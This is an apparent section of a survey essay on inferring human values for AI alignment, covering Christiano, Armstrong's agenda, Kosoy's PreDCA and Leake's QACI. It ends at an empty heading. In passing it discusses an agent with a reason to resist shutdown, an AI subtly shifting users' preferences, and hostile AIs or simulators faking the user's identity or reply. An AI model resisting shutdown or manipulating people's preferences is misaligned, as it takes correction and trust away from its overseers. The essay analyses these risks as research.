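In a problem Christiano calls easy goal inference, we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and we must find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers even this idealised version wide open. A perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate them. To do better, the machine needs to know which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes, so Christiano calls the model of errors "the main affair".

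In an online discussion, another participant thought about 100 lines of mathematics might solve the easy problem. The program would describe a general agent with a world model, a planner and a slot for a utility function, and perfect data would fill in the rest. Christiano replied that the data would produce an excellent predictor, but the function in the slot might not represent the person's values. It could instead predict the person's next action and return 1 if the agent takes it.

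For example, suppose Bob plays chess to win but blunders on one move in 20. A model in which Bob plays perfectly and values winning predicts none of the blunders, while a model in which he values making "the move Bob would make" predicts all of them, so with enough data we would choose the second model. If we then give the utility function from that model to a stronger chess program, the program will reproduce Bob's blunders.

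The other participant suggested training the world model separately and limiting it to the complexity of the human cortex. Christiano expected such assumptions to become complicated and doubted that the resulting systems could compete with ones designed more directly. The participant eventually concluded that inferring values from behaviour might require reverse engineering the brain.

### Recent results on what behaviour reveals

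In narrow tasks, a simple model of errors is often enough. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that a 360-million-parameter model for Google Maps learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. They compare inverse reinforcement learning with dynamic discrete choice, a branch of economics that also infers preferences from sequences of choices. Both fields assume that people maximise expected reward, and both face the problem that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

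The ambiguity remains even if we know exactly how a person plans. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that the choices of such a person determine the reward only up to a change of the form

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β × (the average of Φ over the next states)

where Φ assigns any number to each state and β is the discount factor. The added terms cancel along any path, so they never affect the person's choices. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions.

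Suppose Bob can walk to a café or a park, and future rewards count in full (β = 1). Walking to either is worth −1. Being at the café is worth 3 and being at the park is worth 1, so the totals are 2 and 0. Now let Φ be 5 at the café and 0 elsewhere. Walking to the café is then worth −6 and being there is worth 8, so the total is still 2. The park's total is also unchanged, so we can't tell from where Bob walks which function is right.

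The difference matters when a machine gives Bob options he never had before. Suppose it can drive him to the park, or enter him in a draw that gives him a 30% chance of a seat at the café and otherwise leaves him at home with nothing. The park is worth 1 under both functions, but the draw is worth 0.9 under the original and 2.4 under the altered one. The machine would therefore drive him to the park if it used the original function and enter him in the draw if it used the altered one.

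Beliefs are similarly difficult to infer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's model of the world as only partly identifiable from its actions, which limits what anyone can predict about the agent in new situations. People also learn, but earlier methods for correcting human errors assumed a policy that stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops that assumption and infers the reward of someone who is still learning.

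### What the inside of a brain adds

The no-free-lunch result does not directly apply to Ku's program, because the program examines how a brain produces behaviour as well as the behaviour. If the woman's brain compares the two drinks before she picks one, pure habit is a poor description of it. A utility function with a hidden prediction of her actions would also have to correspond to something in her brain.

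But the brain's anatomy alone doesn't identify its preferences. The neuroscience-minded commenter Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it would not without a function that turns brain states into beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong answered with an essay, *Learning human preferences*, in which he represents an agent as a diagram of connected modules and considers which labels belong on them. One reader compared this to reading a program after someone has replaced all its variable names with random strings. We can see which module sends signals to which, but not which one holds the preferences. If the modules for beliefs and preferences have the same connections, we can swap their labels. We can also reduce both to modules that only pass signals along and call everything else the "action selector", which recreates the agent that acts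 from habit.

In the coffee example, one brain signal might be higher for the drink the woman takes. We can call it value and say that she maximises it, or call it cost, reverse the sign of everything she wants, and say that she chooses badly. The criteria in Ku's program rule out the second reading because they favour agents that choose suitable means to their ends. This is sensible, but it is an assumption about people rather than something the program finds in the brain. Taken too far, it would favour the reading in which every choice is perfect, so the program needs the structure of the brain to limit it. Nobody can yet run the program on a brain to see whether its criteria are balanced correctly. Kosoy's measure for assigning utility functions to programs is another attempt to make such criteria exact.

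A commenter on Armstrong's essay was more optimistic about finding the right labels. When hockey teams change ends after the first period, what happens next is much easier to describe if we know that each team wants to score in the other's goal. The commenter argued that if preferences help people predict behaviour in this way, an AI should find the concept useful too. Armstrong replied that people have an instinctive theory of mind that makes this division seem simple, and an AI without one might divide things differently. He thought only experiments could settle the question.

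### Armstrong's agenda

Mindermann and Armstrong think it may still be possible to learn values. People often agree about what others want and what mistakes they make, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would determine the rest. Armstrong's later essay suggests some candidates, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting indicate anger.

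In 2019, Armstrong published a research agenda for supplying these assumptions. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people provide the right assumptions and definitions and the AI does most of the inference. The central assumption is that preferences exist in people's mental models. A partial preference compares situations that differ in one respect, as when someone imagines being rich instead of poor. Each partial preference has a weight that reflects its strength. Armstrong stresses that calling these "preferences" is a choice, and that nothing in the universe forces us to make it.

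Nobody has all their partial preferences in mind at once, so the method also counts those a person would form in answer to short hypothetical questions. The questions must be brief because a long conversation could create new preferences. The method then extends each preference to cover all possible situations, puts the preferences on a common scale and takes their weighted sum. A person's preferences about their own preferences adjust the weights. For example, if Bob's wish for dessert has a weight of 0.6 and his wish to eat healthily has a weight of 0.5, the wish for dessert outweighs the wish to eat healthily. If he also wants to be less impulsive, and this halves the weight of his wish for dessert to 0.3, the wish to eat healthily outweighs it.

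Ku asks what people would value if they met their own standards better, whereas Armstrong combines what they value at about the present. In Armstrong's approach, a selfish person's utility function will therefore be selfish, unless that person wants to be otherwise. Armstrong prefers this to a search for ideal values because he knows of no reliable way to find them. He also hopes that many ways of combining the preferences would avoid disaster.

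The step that extends a preference to all situations drew the most direct objection. One commenter valued the existence of pleasant conscious experiences but could not tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, and did not see how standard machine learning could find out. Armstrong agreed that it could not yet do so, and said the problem belonged to an earlier part of the agenda, which has to connect the symbols in a person's mental models to things in the world. Concept extrapolation, which he later discussed on AXRP, addresses the same problem.

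Since no machine could carry out the full procedure, Armstrong argued that a rough approximation would be enough to prevent the worst outcomes. He reasoned that if people can see that a world of total loneliness conflicts with their preferences, a highly intelligent AI can see it too. The same commenter pointed out that this assumes the exact procedure is a good definition of what people want. If it is not, a better approximation would bring the AI closer to the wrong goal.

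Armstrong also thinks most people would probably reject a machine's account of what they really prefer, and that account could not easily include a preference for rejecting any such account. He suggested involving people in the process and perhaps, if the utility function seemed safe, letting the AI subtly shift their preferences towards it. A commenter objected that anyone who discovered this would trust the AI less and have more reason to rebel.

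## Kosoy's proposal: infer the user's utility function from the programs the world runs

Vanessa Kosoy hopes that a general mathematical theory of agents will provide the assumptions needed to infer preferences from the structure of a brain, whereas Armstrong expects people to provide them. In her proposal, an AI system works out which programs the physical world is running, identifies which one is its user, infers that program's utility function and maximises it. She introduced the scheme in 2022 as PreDCA, short for "precursor detection, classification and assistance", and has since renamed it twice.

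PreDCA builds on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in 2021. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* explains that AIXI's hypotheses predict the agent's own observations, which makes some absurd ideas look plausible. Suppose someone throws a towel over the agent's camera. "All the pixels are black" is a simple event in terms of observations, so a hypothesis in which the laws of physics change at that moment is only slightly longer than one in which they don't. In physical terms, the camera and the towel are complicated arrangements of matter, so a law that singled them out would be very long. Kosoy and Appel therefore want hypotheses that describe the whole world, including the agent, from outside. This also removes one of the attackers' advantages in the malign prior argument.

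### Beliefs about physics and about programs

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. The agent calculates an act's expected utility under every distribution in the set and judges the act by the lowest result. Suppose the walker with the umbrella knows only that the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.7. Taking the umbrella still scores 5. Leaving it at home scores between 3 and 8, so the walker counts it as 3 and takes the umbrella. A walker who used the average chance of rain, 0.45, would leave the umbrella at home, because that would score 5.5.

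The sets allow an agent to learn about a world it can't fully describe. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an interview with Filan, Kosoy discussed an agent that sees one bit a day. The bits follow a pattern on even days, but on odd days they behave in a way the agent has never considered. An ordinary Bayesian agent must assign probabilities to the odd bits too. If it treats them as fair coin tosses and they are not, it may fail to learn even the pattern on the even days. A set that allows the odd bits to be anything avoids this mistake. An agent that is part of the world always faces some version of this problem, because it can't contain a full description of something larger than itself.

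A physicalist hypothesis covers the outputs of programs as well as the state of the physical world. We can picture a "computational universe" as a table that lists an output for every program in some large set. Only one table is correct, but the agent can't run every program to find out which. The hypothesis connects tables to physical states, for example by specifying that a robot turns left if its control program returns 0 and right if it returns 1.

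### The bridge transform

The bridge transform turns a hypothesis of this kind into beliefs about which programs the world is running. The world is running a program if the physical world would have been different had that program returned a different output.

To make this exact, let y be the table of outputs, x the physical state, and α the set of tables that the physical facts leave open. If every table in α gives program P the same output, the world is running P. Given a hypothesis Θ, the transform returns every distribution over the triples (y, α, x) that meets two conditions:

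- The table y always belongs to α.
- Take any rule s that replaces tables with other tables. If we change y to s(y), discard the cases where s(y) is not in α, and then ignore α, the resulting distribution over tables and physical states belongs to Θ.

In other words, we can change the outputs of programs that the world isn't running and leave the physical facts as they are. (The sets include distributions that add up to less than 1, so we may discard cases.)

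Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if P returns 1, and with probability 0.2 if P returns 0. Whatever P returns, the lamp is on with probability at least 0.2 and off with probability at least 0.1. A mechanism that ignores P could account for this shared 0.3, but not for the other 0.7. The probability that the world is running P is therefore at least 0.7. Kosoy and Appel prove that, for any program with two possible outputs, this probability is at least the total variation distance between the outcome distributions for the two outputs, which here is 0.9 − 0.2.

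The transform would be useless with ordinary probabilities because, as Kosoy explained in the discussion of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, it would treat more or less every program as running. Asking whether the universe is running a program makes sense only if the agent is too uncertain about the output to describe its uncertainty with a single probability. If the agent already knows the output, as with a sum like 2 + 2, the program always counts as running.

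The agent must also apply the transform to each hypothesis separately. Suppose the lamp shows P's output under one hypothesis and the opposite under another. The world is running P in both cases. But if the agent averages the hypotheses first, the lamp may carry no information about P, so P may seem not to be running.

An agent uses the same method to find itself. It knows its own source code, so it looks for places where the world runs that code and expects to observe the inputs the code receives there. Kosoy told Filan that the agent can more or less ignore a world that doesn't contain it.

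### Utility as a function of running programs

In this theory, utility depends on which programs are running and what they output. Kosoy and Appel hold that value belongs to computations, not to the physical processes that carry them out. A selfish agent cares about runs of its own code. An agent that wants gliders, which are moving patterns in the Game of Life, cares about runs of the program that updates the game's cells. An agent that wants diamonds cares about simulations of whatever theory of physics its designer used to define diamond. Kosoy and Appel suggest that human values work in much the same way, because most of what people value involves other people, and the brain seems to contain an implicit "theory of people" that could define these values.

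Kosoy answers the ontological crises that de Blanc described by defining the utility function on programs. Hypotheses differ in their physical states but share the same list of programs, so the utility function never needs translating between them. The designer still has to choose how to define things such as diamond. Whether the definition uses visible properties or molecular structure may make no difference in our universe but could matter in another. Basing utility on computations also takes a position on what is valuable. Someone who wants a real forest rather than a perfect simulation of one would have to express the difference in terms of programs.

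### Scoring a candidate utility function

The next step is to decide which running programs are agents and what their utility functions are. Let K(U) be the length in bits of the shortest description of a candidate utility function U. The weight of U as an account of what a program G is trying to achieve is proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy does at least as well as G, by U)

The numerator favours simple functions, and the denominator favours functions that few random policies satisfy as well as G does.

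For example, suppose a program picks one item from each of five trays of four items. Only one item is red in each of the first four trays, but every item in the last tray is red. The program picks a red item each time. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible policies, all equally likely. The description lengths are invented, so the weights are only illustrative.

| Candidate utility function | Length in bits | Share of policies that do as well | Weight |
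|---|---|---|---|
| The first item is red | 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Every item is red | 6 | 1/256 | 4 |
| Act exactly as this program does | 14 | 1/1,024 | 1/16 |
| No item is red | 7 | 1 | 1/128 |

"Every item is red" has about 93% of the total weight. "Act exactly as this program does" describes the behaviour more precisely, but it adds more bits to the description than the extra precision makes up for. "No item is red" matches the anti-rational reading of the woman who drinks coffee in the morning. It scores badly because every policy satisfies it at least as well as the program does. *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (Soto, 2022) gives a similar example. If Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket, "pick red things" describes her aim more naturally than the full list.

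A candidate utility function can score well without predicting every action. Bob, the chess player, blunders on one move in 20. A function that rewards winning doesn't predict those blunders, but it still scores well because very few random policies win as often as he does.

A reader of Kosoy's proposal pointed out that the result depends on how the random policies are drawn. Suppose the program goes through the same five trays ten times, and 14 bits still suffice to describe it. A random policy copies all 50 picks with probability 2^(−100), so "act exactly as this program does" has a weight of 2^86, while "every item is red" has a weight of only 2^74. The same could happen with a person, whose choices far outnumber the bits needed to describe a brain. Kosoy and Appel suggest drawing the random policies from a simplicity prior instead. A policy with a 14-bit description is then drawn with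 probability of about 2^(−14) or more, so the weight of "act exactly as this program does" can't be much above 1, however long the program runs.

Kosoy's overview of her research, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), uses this kind of reasoning against Mindermann and Armstrong's claim that behaviour alone can't reveal a utility function. But the score also depends on beliefs, because it compares policies by their expected utility. If Alice carries an umbrella on a dry day, she may have seen a bad forecast or may simply like umbrellas. Kosoy would therefore infer the person's prior along with their utility function. Halving the probability of an outcome and doubling its utility leaves every choice the same, so she suggests trying to recover only the product of probability and utility.

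### From precursors to the user

PreDCA combines the bridge transform and the score. For each of its hypotheses about the world, the AI would do the following:

1. Find its precursors. An agent H is a precursor of the AI if there is some policy that H could have followed under which the AI's code would never have run.
2. Discard the hypothesis if any precursor is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. Such a hypothesis probably describes a simulation run by outside agents.
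3. Decide which of the remaining precursors are human, or which one is the user.
4. Infer their utility functions and combine them if there are several.

The AI then chooses the policy that does best by these utility functions, weighted by the probabilities of the hypotheses.

The person who presses the start button is a precursor. Soto notes that the person's cat may be one too, because it could have gnawed through the power cable, and so may distant aliens who could have invaded long ago. Kosoy proposes identifying the user as the agent with the shortest and tightest causal loop with the AI. Suppose the AI starts up in a room with one person, who reads everything it displays while a camera records the person's reactions. If the AI acted at random for a moment, the person's observations would reveal almost everything about those actions, and no other agent would receive so much information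 so quickly.

The AI uses the utility function the user had before the AI began to affect the user, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants. Because the user is a program, the definition also covers what that program would do in situations that never arise. Soto adds that there is no reward signal for the AI to tamper with. The AI learns about the user the same way it learns about everything else in the world.

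These steps define what the AI should maximise, but not how to calculate it. Kosoy hopes that some feasible algorithm will approximate the result without checking every hypothesis, but nobody has yet described one.

### The monotonicity restriction

In the original theory, the bridge transform can show that a program is running, but never that it isn't. The lamp might have microscopic features that depend on programs nobody has considered. Kosoy and Appel wanted an agent's beliefs to become only more precise as it learns such details, so their hypotheses always allow that more programs may be running.

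An agent that judges its acts by the worst case can't act on a wish that some program not run. Suppose only two programs matter: a happy life and a life of torment. The designer chooses the utilities in the middle column. But any program the agent doesn't know to be running might be running too, so the agent acts on the lowest utility still possible.

| Programs known to be running | Utility the designer chose | Utility the agent acts on |
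|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −5 |
| Happy life only | 5 | 0 |
| Torment only | −5 | −5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The agent will still create the happy life, but it has no reason to prevent the torment. Under this restriction, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, running an extra program can never make things worse, so the destruction of everything that matters is always the worst outcome. For a selfish agent, the worst outcome is death, so it has a reason to resist being shut down, and extra copies of itself can never make things worse.

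Most people can imagine a world that is worse than nothing, which conflicts with the principle. Kosoy and Appel considered several explanations. Human beings may not be perfect physicalists, or the theory may contain a mistake. Apparent exceptions may also come from beliefs about an afterlife, since an agent that expects some chance of one need not rank death last. Finally, they considered accepting the principle. Ignoring the additional programs would remove the restriction, but learning more detail would then no longer reliably narrow the agent's beliefs.

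They expected the practical damage to be small. An AI with the restriction would choose wrongly between total destruction and something worse, but it would face that choice only if something had already gone badly wrong. It might also create several separate worlds, some good and some bad, although it would usually have no incentive to do so. This is less reassuring for someone mainly concerned about suffering, because an AI might simulate people to predict them, and the restriction would stop it from treating any suffering in those simulations as bad.

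Kosoy later sketched a solution, and Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) sets out definitions without the restriction. In the revised theory, a hypothesis can specify directly which programs are running and need not allow for any others. It must still be consistent, so if a program's output determines whether another program runs, for example, the first program must be running as well. The agent in the table can then act on the utilities its designer chose and will prevent the torment. Kosoy had considered monotonicity by far the biggest problem with the framework, and in a note added to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she calls the solution "seemingly satisfactory".

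### Whether the AI would find the right user

The definition of a precursor can fail even in the most ordinary case, where an engineer builds the AI. If a hypothesis implies that the engineer certainly builds it, then supposing otherwise contradicts the hypothesis, and the theory gives no useful answer. Kosoy suggests also considering vaguer versions of the hypothesis that are not much more complex, in the hope that some of them leave the engineer's choice open. She lists gaps in the definition of a precursor among her main concerns.

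The proposal also needs a way to classify the precursors. Kosoy had no concrete plan for this in 2022 because it requires knowledge from outside computer science, such as a rough model of the human brain. The test based on causal loops makes the task easier but doesn't replace the search for precursors. Without that search, an AI could create a new agent, put it in the right position and treat it as the user. The designers must also make sure the room contains no other agents. Kosoy compares the danger to the film *The Fly*, in which a scientist's experiment goes wrong because an insect is in the machine.

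False evidence about the user's identity could change the AI's decisions without any error in its reasoning. Suppose the user is Alice under some hypotheses and Bob under others. Alice would give plan A a utility of 0.9 and plan B 0.6, while Bob would give them 0.1 and 0.8. If the AI assigns a probability of 0.8 to the user being Alice, plan A has the higher expected utility, 0.74 to 0.64. If misleading evidence lowers that probability to 0.6, plan B has the higher expected utility, 0.68 to 0.58. Outside agents who simulated the AI's surroundings could try to produce such evidence, and Kosoy acknowledged that they might arrange a simulation in which one of them counts as the user.

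Her main reply is an informal conjecture that two physicalist agents will reach similar beliefs if they live in the same universe, start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. If Alice can see Bob clearly, simulators who want to deceive her must simulate Bob in detail too. A physicalist Bob would then expect to be in the simulation as often as Alice does. This would not hold for agents like AIXI, because each would give extra weight to simulations of its own point of view. If the conjecture is true, the AI can't come to believe in a simulation that the user would have reason to reject.

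The conjecture needs a proof, and it may not apply to people. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves open whether humans reason as physicalist agents and whether a crude simulation of the user would be enough to fool the AI. Kosoy suggests that the AI could also accept crude simulations as the user. An early version of the conjecture included a possible condition that the two agents have similar utility functions. That condition would make the argument circular, because the AI is supposed to get its utility function from the user.

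One critic argued that trouble could also arise outside the hypotheses. If the AI updates its beliefs using complicated shortcuts, an unwanted optimiser inside those shortcuts might favour hypotheses that describe the user slightly wrongly. Kosoy replied that the AI would use an algorithm that has been proved, or at least conjectured, to converge to the correct hypothesis. The critic accepted this, but no such algorithm exists yet for a world as complicated as ours.

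### Whether a utility function is there to find

People often object that humans are too inconsistent to have utility functions. Kosoy answers that asking whether an AI is safe or good already assumes that people have fairly definite values. She compares these values to the sun's centre of mass, a concept astronomers use without difficulty even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. If a person turns out to contain several agents, or to have preferences that change over time, she would extend the theory after studying the simpler case of one agent with fixed preferences.

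The theory itself has a harder problem. Kosoy expects the score to identify a utility function almost exactly only as the agent approaches perfect rationality, but a perfectly rational user would not need help. With a less rational user, mistakes about the utility function could cancel out everything the AI gains by pursuing it more effectively. Kosoy proposes judging people's rationality relative to the computing power they have. A person might use their brain nearly as well as anyone could, and an AI with the same goals and a faster computer could still do much better.

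Even if the user is perfectly rational, their behavior may not determine a unique utility function. Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is optimal for two utility functions, the functions are essentially the same. In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader asked about small changes to the utility of outcomes that the agent never brings about. For example, if a strange Go position is worth −1.01 instead of −1, the winning strategy should stay the same. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was "obviously false" as stated, because one can set utility to 0 after any action the agent never takes, and another reader found a different counterexample. A weaker version may still be true, but an AI that opens up new possibilities will often have to evaluate outcomes that the user never brought about.

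The score is also uncomputable, since no program can calculate K(U) in general, and measuring how well a policy performs involves the universal prior. The score also ignores running time, which distorts the results. A commenter described a short program that takes a utility function U and spends an extremely long time searching for the best actions. Its policy may be close to optimal, but the program needs only a few more bits than U. A policy with such a short description can't be very rare under a simplicity prior, so the program barely counts as an agent under this score. Kosoy replied that she knew of this problem and regarded the unbounded version as a toy model. A realistic version would use a measure of complexity that takes computing time into account.

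Even if the AI inferred the user's utility function correctly, the user would have little control afterwards. Once the AI was confident that it had identified the user, it would defer to that person only as far as the inferred utility function required. Kosoy lists this as a weakness, although she finds the idea of an AI that always accepts correction too vague to formalise. Soto adds that the scheme is acceptable only if maximising the utility functions of people alive today leaves room for later moral progress, or if fixing present values is ethically acceptable.

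### The programme in 2026

Kosoy now calls the theory Formal Computational Realism and the proposal Computational Superimitation. Superimitation means pursuing another agent's goals more effectively than that agent does. The 2023 version drops any hypothesis that contains no user or more than one. It can also add a round of bargaining among the possible users, so that each can concede matters that others care about more.

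In 2023, Kosoy described the proposal as an informal model. She planned to first develop the theory of agents, then prove results about toy versions of the proposal, and then gradually make the assumptions more realistic. Her group's recent work is mostly on the underlying theory. Kosoy lists a paper on learners that may give several answers at once and another, led by Appel, on making decisions with sets of probability distributions. A paper on predicting sequences followed in April 2026.

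The group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), is small. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's undated appeal to fund a third researcher, lists only her and Appel as the team and reports that the group spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The appeal raised nothing on the site where she posted it.

Kosoy hopes that CORAL will eventually build a superintelligent AI based on the proposal or a successor. She says this should happen only after the theory is far more developed and the group has tested its assumptions on scaled-down models. CORAL would support a worldwide moratorium that also applied to CORAL. Without one, it would not promise to wait for academic consensus if other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause.

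## Question-answer counterfactual intervals: utility defined through a person's answer

Kosoy's AI has to recognise its user among all the programs the world is running. Tamsin Leake, founder of a small European nonprofit called Orthogonal, wanted more assurance that such an AI would pick the right person and not a nearby fly or evolution. Leake's alternative starts from a computer file. A person receives a large block of random data and has about a week to store another block as a reply. The AI's goal depends on the reply this person would have stored if the random data had been a question in plain English. Leake named the scheme QACI, for "question-answer counterfactual interval".

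Leake and Persson (2023) give the full mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. Leake's companion piece, *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, explains the reasons for it through a conversation between anime characters. In the real world the person sees only random data and has nothing to answer, so the formula contains no actual reply. The week also ends before anyone starts the AI, so the AI has no opportunity to influence the person.

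### Finding a file in a possible world

The formula begins with a distribution over possible universes. Each has a starting state, from which a quantum version of a universal Turing machine computes later states, possibly in many branches. A state that appears after n steps of computation gets a weight proportional to 1/(n + 1)². Halving the weight at every step, which Leake considered, would give late states almost no weight, about 10^(−301) after 1,000 steps compared with about 10^(−6) under the chosen rule.

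To find the file in a world-state ω, the formula considers pairs of programs, f and g:

f(ω) = (b, τ)

g(b′, τ) = ω′

The program f separates the block of data b from everything else in the world, τ. The program g combines τ with a replacement block b′ of the same length to produce a new world-state ω′. Applying f to ω′ must return b′ and τ, whatever the replacement was.

Suppose the whole world is a row of four cells, 1011, and the file is the 10 on the left. f returns the file, 10, and the remainder, 11. To replace the file with 01, g builds 0111, from which f returns 01 and the same remainder, as required. But a destructive pair of programs can pass the same test. If f returns 10 and an empty remainder, and g fills the missing cells with zeros, the replacement produces 0100. f still returns 01 and an empty remainder, although the rest of the world has changed from 11 to 00.

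Leake and Persson therefore give each pair a weight:

simplicity of (f, g) × weight of ω × average over b′ of [shared past of ω and ω′ / running time of f and g]

Two world-states share a past to the extent that the same earlier states lead to both. This counts against the destructive pair, because few histories would produce the same world with half its contents erased. For each pair of programs, the formula keeps only the matching world-states with the highest weight, which should be the earliest ones. The simplicity term measures f and g together, so a fact that both programs use counts only once.

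A world-state that no history leads to shares no past with any other. In a deterministic universe, the computer could not have produced any other file, so the correct location would get a weight of zero. Quantum randomness avoids this problem. An earlier post, *QACI: the problem of blob location, causality, and counterfactuals*, suggests that replacing a quantum-random file might mean finding the branch where the random source produced a different string. In a tiny fraction of branches, that string is a question in English.

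### Why a file is easier to point to than a diamond

The agent in Arbital's diamond example had to find carbon atoms in a model of physics that might not contain any. In the comments on *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*, Orthogonal's researchers said they consider this problem harder than aligning an AI with people. They expect a reference to pure information to depend less on physics. A file is the same string of bits whether the world is made of atoms or quantum fields.

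A random file is also very unlikely to appear twice by chance. In the earlier example of Alice's keyboard, it took 377 bits to pick out one cubic millimetre and one microsecond in the observable universe, so there are about 2^377 such places. If we read 1,000 bits at each place in some fixed way, the chance of finding a particular random 1,000-bit string anywhere by accident is about 2^(377 − 1,000), or 2^(−623). Leake has in mind files of several gigabytes, for which the chance is far smaller.

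A complicated enough reading rule could still find any file anywhere. Suppose the file is 1011 and some unrelated cells contain 0110. If f flips the first, second and fourth cells, it reads 1011, and g can insert any replacement by reversing the flips. But the rule has to specify which cells to flip, which takes as many bits as the file contains. The file must therefore be long as well as random. For a random file of one gigabyte, specifying the flips adds 8 billion bits to the programs, which makes their weight negligible.

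The designers don't have to define a person. The formula follows the physical consequences of changing the file, and the person matters because they read the file and write the reply. A commenter on *The formal goal is a pointer*, a 2024 defence of the approach, compared this kind of reference to the phrase "the contents of the box I see in front of me", which refers to something even if the speaker doesn't know what is in the box.

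In exchange, the designers hand control to whoever answers. Orthogonal's researchers accept this because they want the AI to carry out human values anyway. They point out that the scheme would also maximise diamond if that person wanted it to.

### From a reply to a score for each action

Once the formula has replaced the file with a question q′, it searches the worlds that follow for a reply r. Most short texts are easy to find in any large world, whether or not anyone wrote them as a reply. The person therefore attaches a signature:

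Sign(r, q′) = hash(r followed by q′), followed by r

The hash is computed from both the reply and the question, so a reply to one question does not count as a reply to another. Leake and Persson provisionally make it 2³¹ bits long, or about 268 megabytes, which leaves roughly 730 megabytes of a one-gigabyte file for the reply. The hash must take so long to compute that f and g cannot do it, or they could add a valid signature to any text they found. The AI must also be unable to compute it, although people must be able to. Leake and Persson suggest using a hash that requires a quantum computer and confining the AI to ordinary computers.

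The first question is a fixed text such as "return a good scoring of actions", followed by enough zeros to fill the file. The person replies with a mathematical expression for a function u, which gives each possible action of the AI a number between 0 and 1. Replies that do not evaluate to such a function count for nothing. Let ℓ stand for a hypothesis about how the universe began and where the question is in it, and let W(ℓ) be its weight. The simplest version of the final formula is

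Score(a) = Σ over ℓ of W(ℓ) × Σ over u of P(u given ℓ) × u(a)

For each ℓ, the probabilities of the functions add up to 1, so a correct location keeps its influence even if the reply is hard to find. The AI then takes the action it expects to score highest.

This differs from Christiano's definition, where the AI tries to raise a fixed number that depends on its own decision. Score is a fixed function, and the AI only has to choose which action to put into it, so it doesn't need to prove what would follow if its own program returned something else. The person who writes u has to work out what each action would lead to.

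Two further blocks of data, called observations, help identify the right world. The designers create the first before the question and the second after it, but before they start the AI. The observations might include a copy of Wikipedia, the AI's code, a language model and an explanation of the scheme. The formula locates both observations and requires the question to come before the second.

### A case with three candidate locations

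Suppose the person is Alice and three places in the world appear to contain her file. The figures below are invented, and the weights are in arbitrary units.

| Candidate location | Simplicity | Weight of world-state | Shared past | Running time | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File on Alice's disk | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Copy in her computer's memory | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Fake copy that a hostile AI makes later | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.10 |

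Counting from the first observation, the fake appears after twice as many steps as the real file, so its world-state has about a quarter of the weight. The rule that keeps only the earliest match does not remove the fake, because a different pair of programs finds it.

The AI can publish a vaccine design (plan A) or give the hostile AI control of a data centre (plan B). From either real location, the formula leads to Alice's reply, which gives A a score of 0.8 and B a score of 0.3. The hostile AI's reply gives A 0 and B 1. The totals are

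Score(A) = 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.52

Score(B) = 0.65 × 0.3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.295

so the AI publishes the design. The correct locations outweigh the false one.

But the result depends on how far apart each reply scores the plans. If Alice thinks B is nearly as good and gives it 0.7, B's total rises to 0.65 × 0.7 + 0.10 = 0.555, and the AI chooses B. The hostile reply determines the choice with less than a sixth of Alice's weight because its scores span the whole range from 0 to 1. Leake suggests giving less weight to extreme scores or giving every function a limited number of votes. Another possibility is to replace the average with Rose, a bargaining rule designed to make threats less effective. Leake and Persson mark both the average and Rose as tentative.

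### Passing the work to later copies

Alice is unlikely to solve moral philosophy in a week, so her reply may contain a further question to herself. For example, she could write an expression that stands for the reply to this question:

QACI("Week 2. Here are my notes so far …")

To evaluate it, the formula replaces the original file with her notes. Another Alice then lives through the same week with the same memories, but she also has the notes, which she can extend and pass on. After 5,200 rounds, the notes contain a century of work, but each Alice has lived through only one week. In Christiano's definition, by contrast, a single simulation continues until the person has finished.

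Alice can also use calculations that no real computer could complete. If her reply includes the output of a program that runs for 10¹⁰⁰ steps, the formula inserts that output into the next Alice's file. She can send the same question to many copies and have another copy compare their replies. The process ends when a copy replies with a scoring function instead of asking for another round.

That copy could begin with a utility function over worlds and score each action by its expected utility. Her expression takes the hypothesis about the universe, the location of the question and both observations as inputs from the formula, so she can use them to define what each action would cause.

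Earlier versions of QACI returned the utility function over worlds, so the AI itself had to work out which action would lead to the best world. Leake and Persson switched to actions because they saw no benefit in restricting the reply to a score for worlds. They add that with this change a weaker AI may also be useful, since people could ask it for a textbook or written advice.

Each round must find the right file. In the example, the real locations have 0.65/0.75, or 87%, of the weight. If every round located the question afresh, the chance of being right ten times in a row would be about 24%. The formula therefore passes the original location to every later round, along with shared information about how to read data from the physical world, such as how a certain laptop stores its memory. Each round can still locate its new reply incorrectly.

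### False locations

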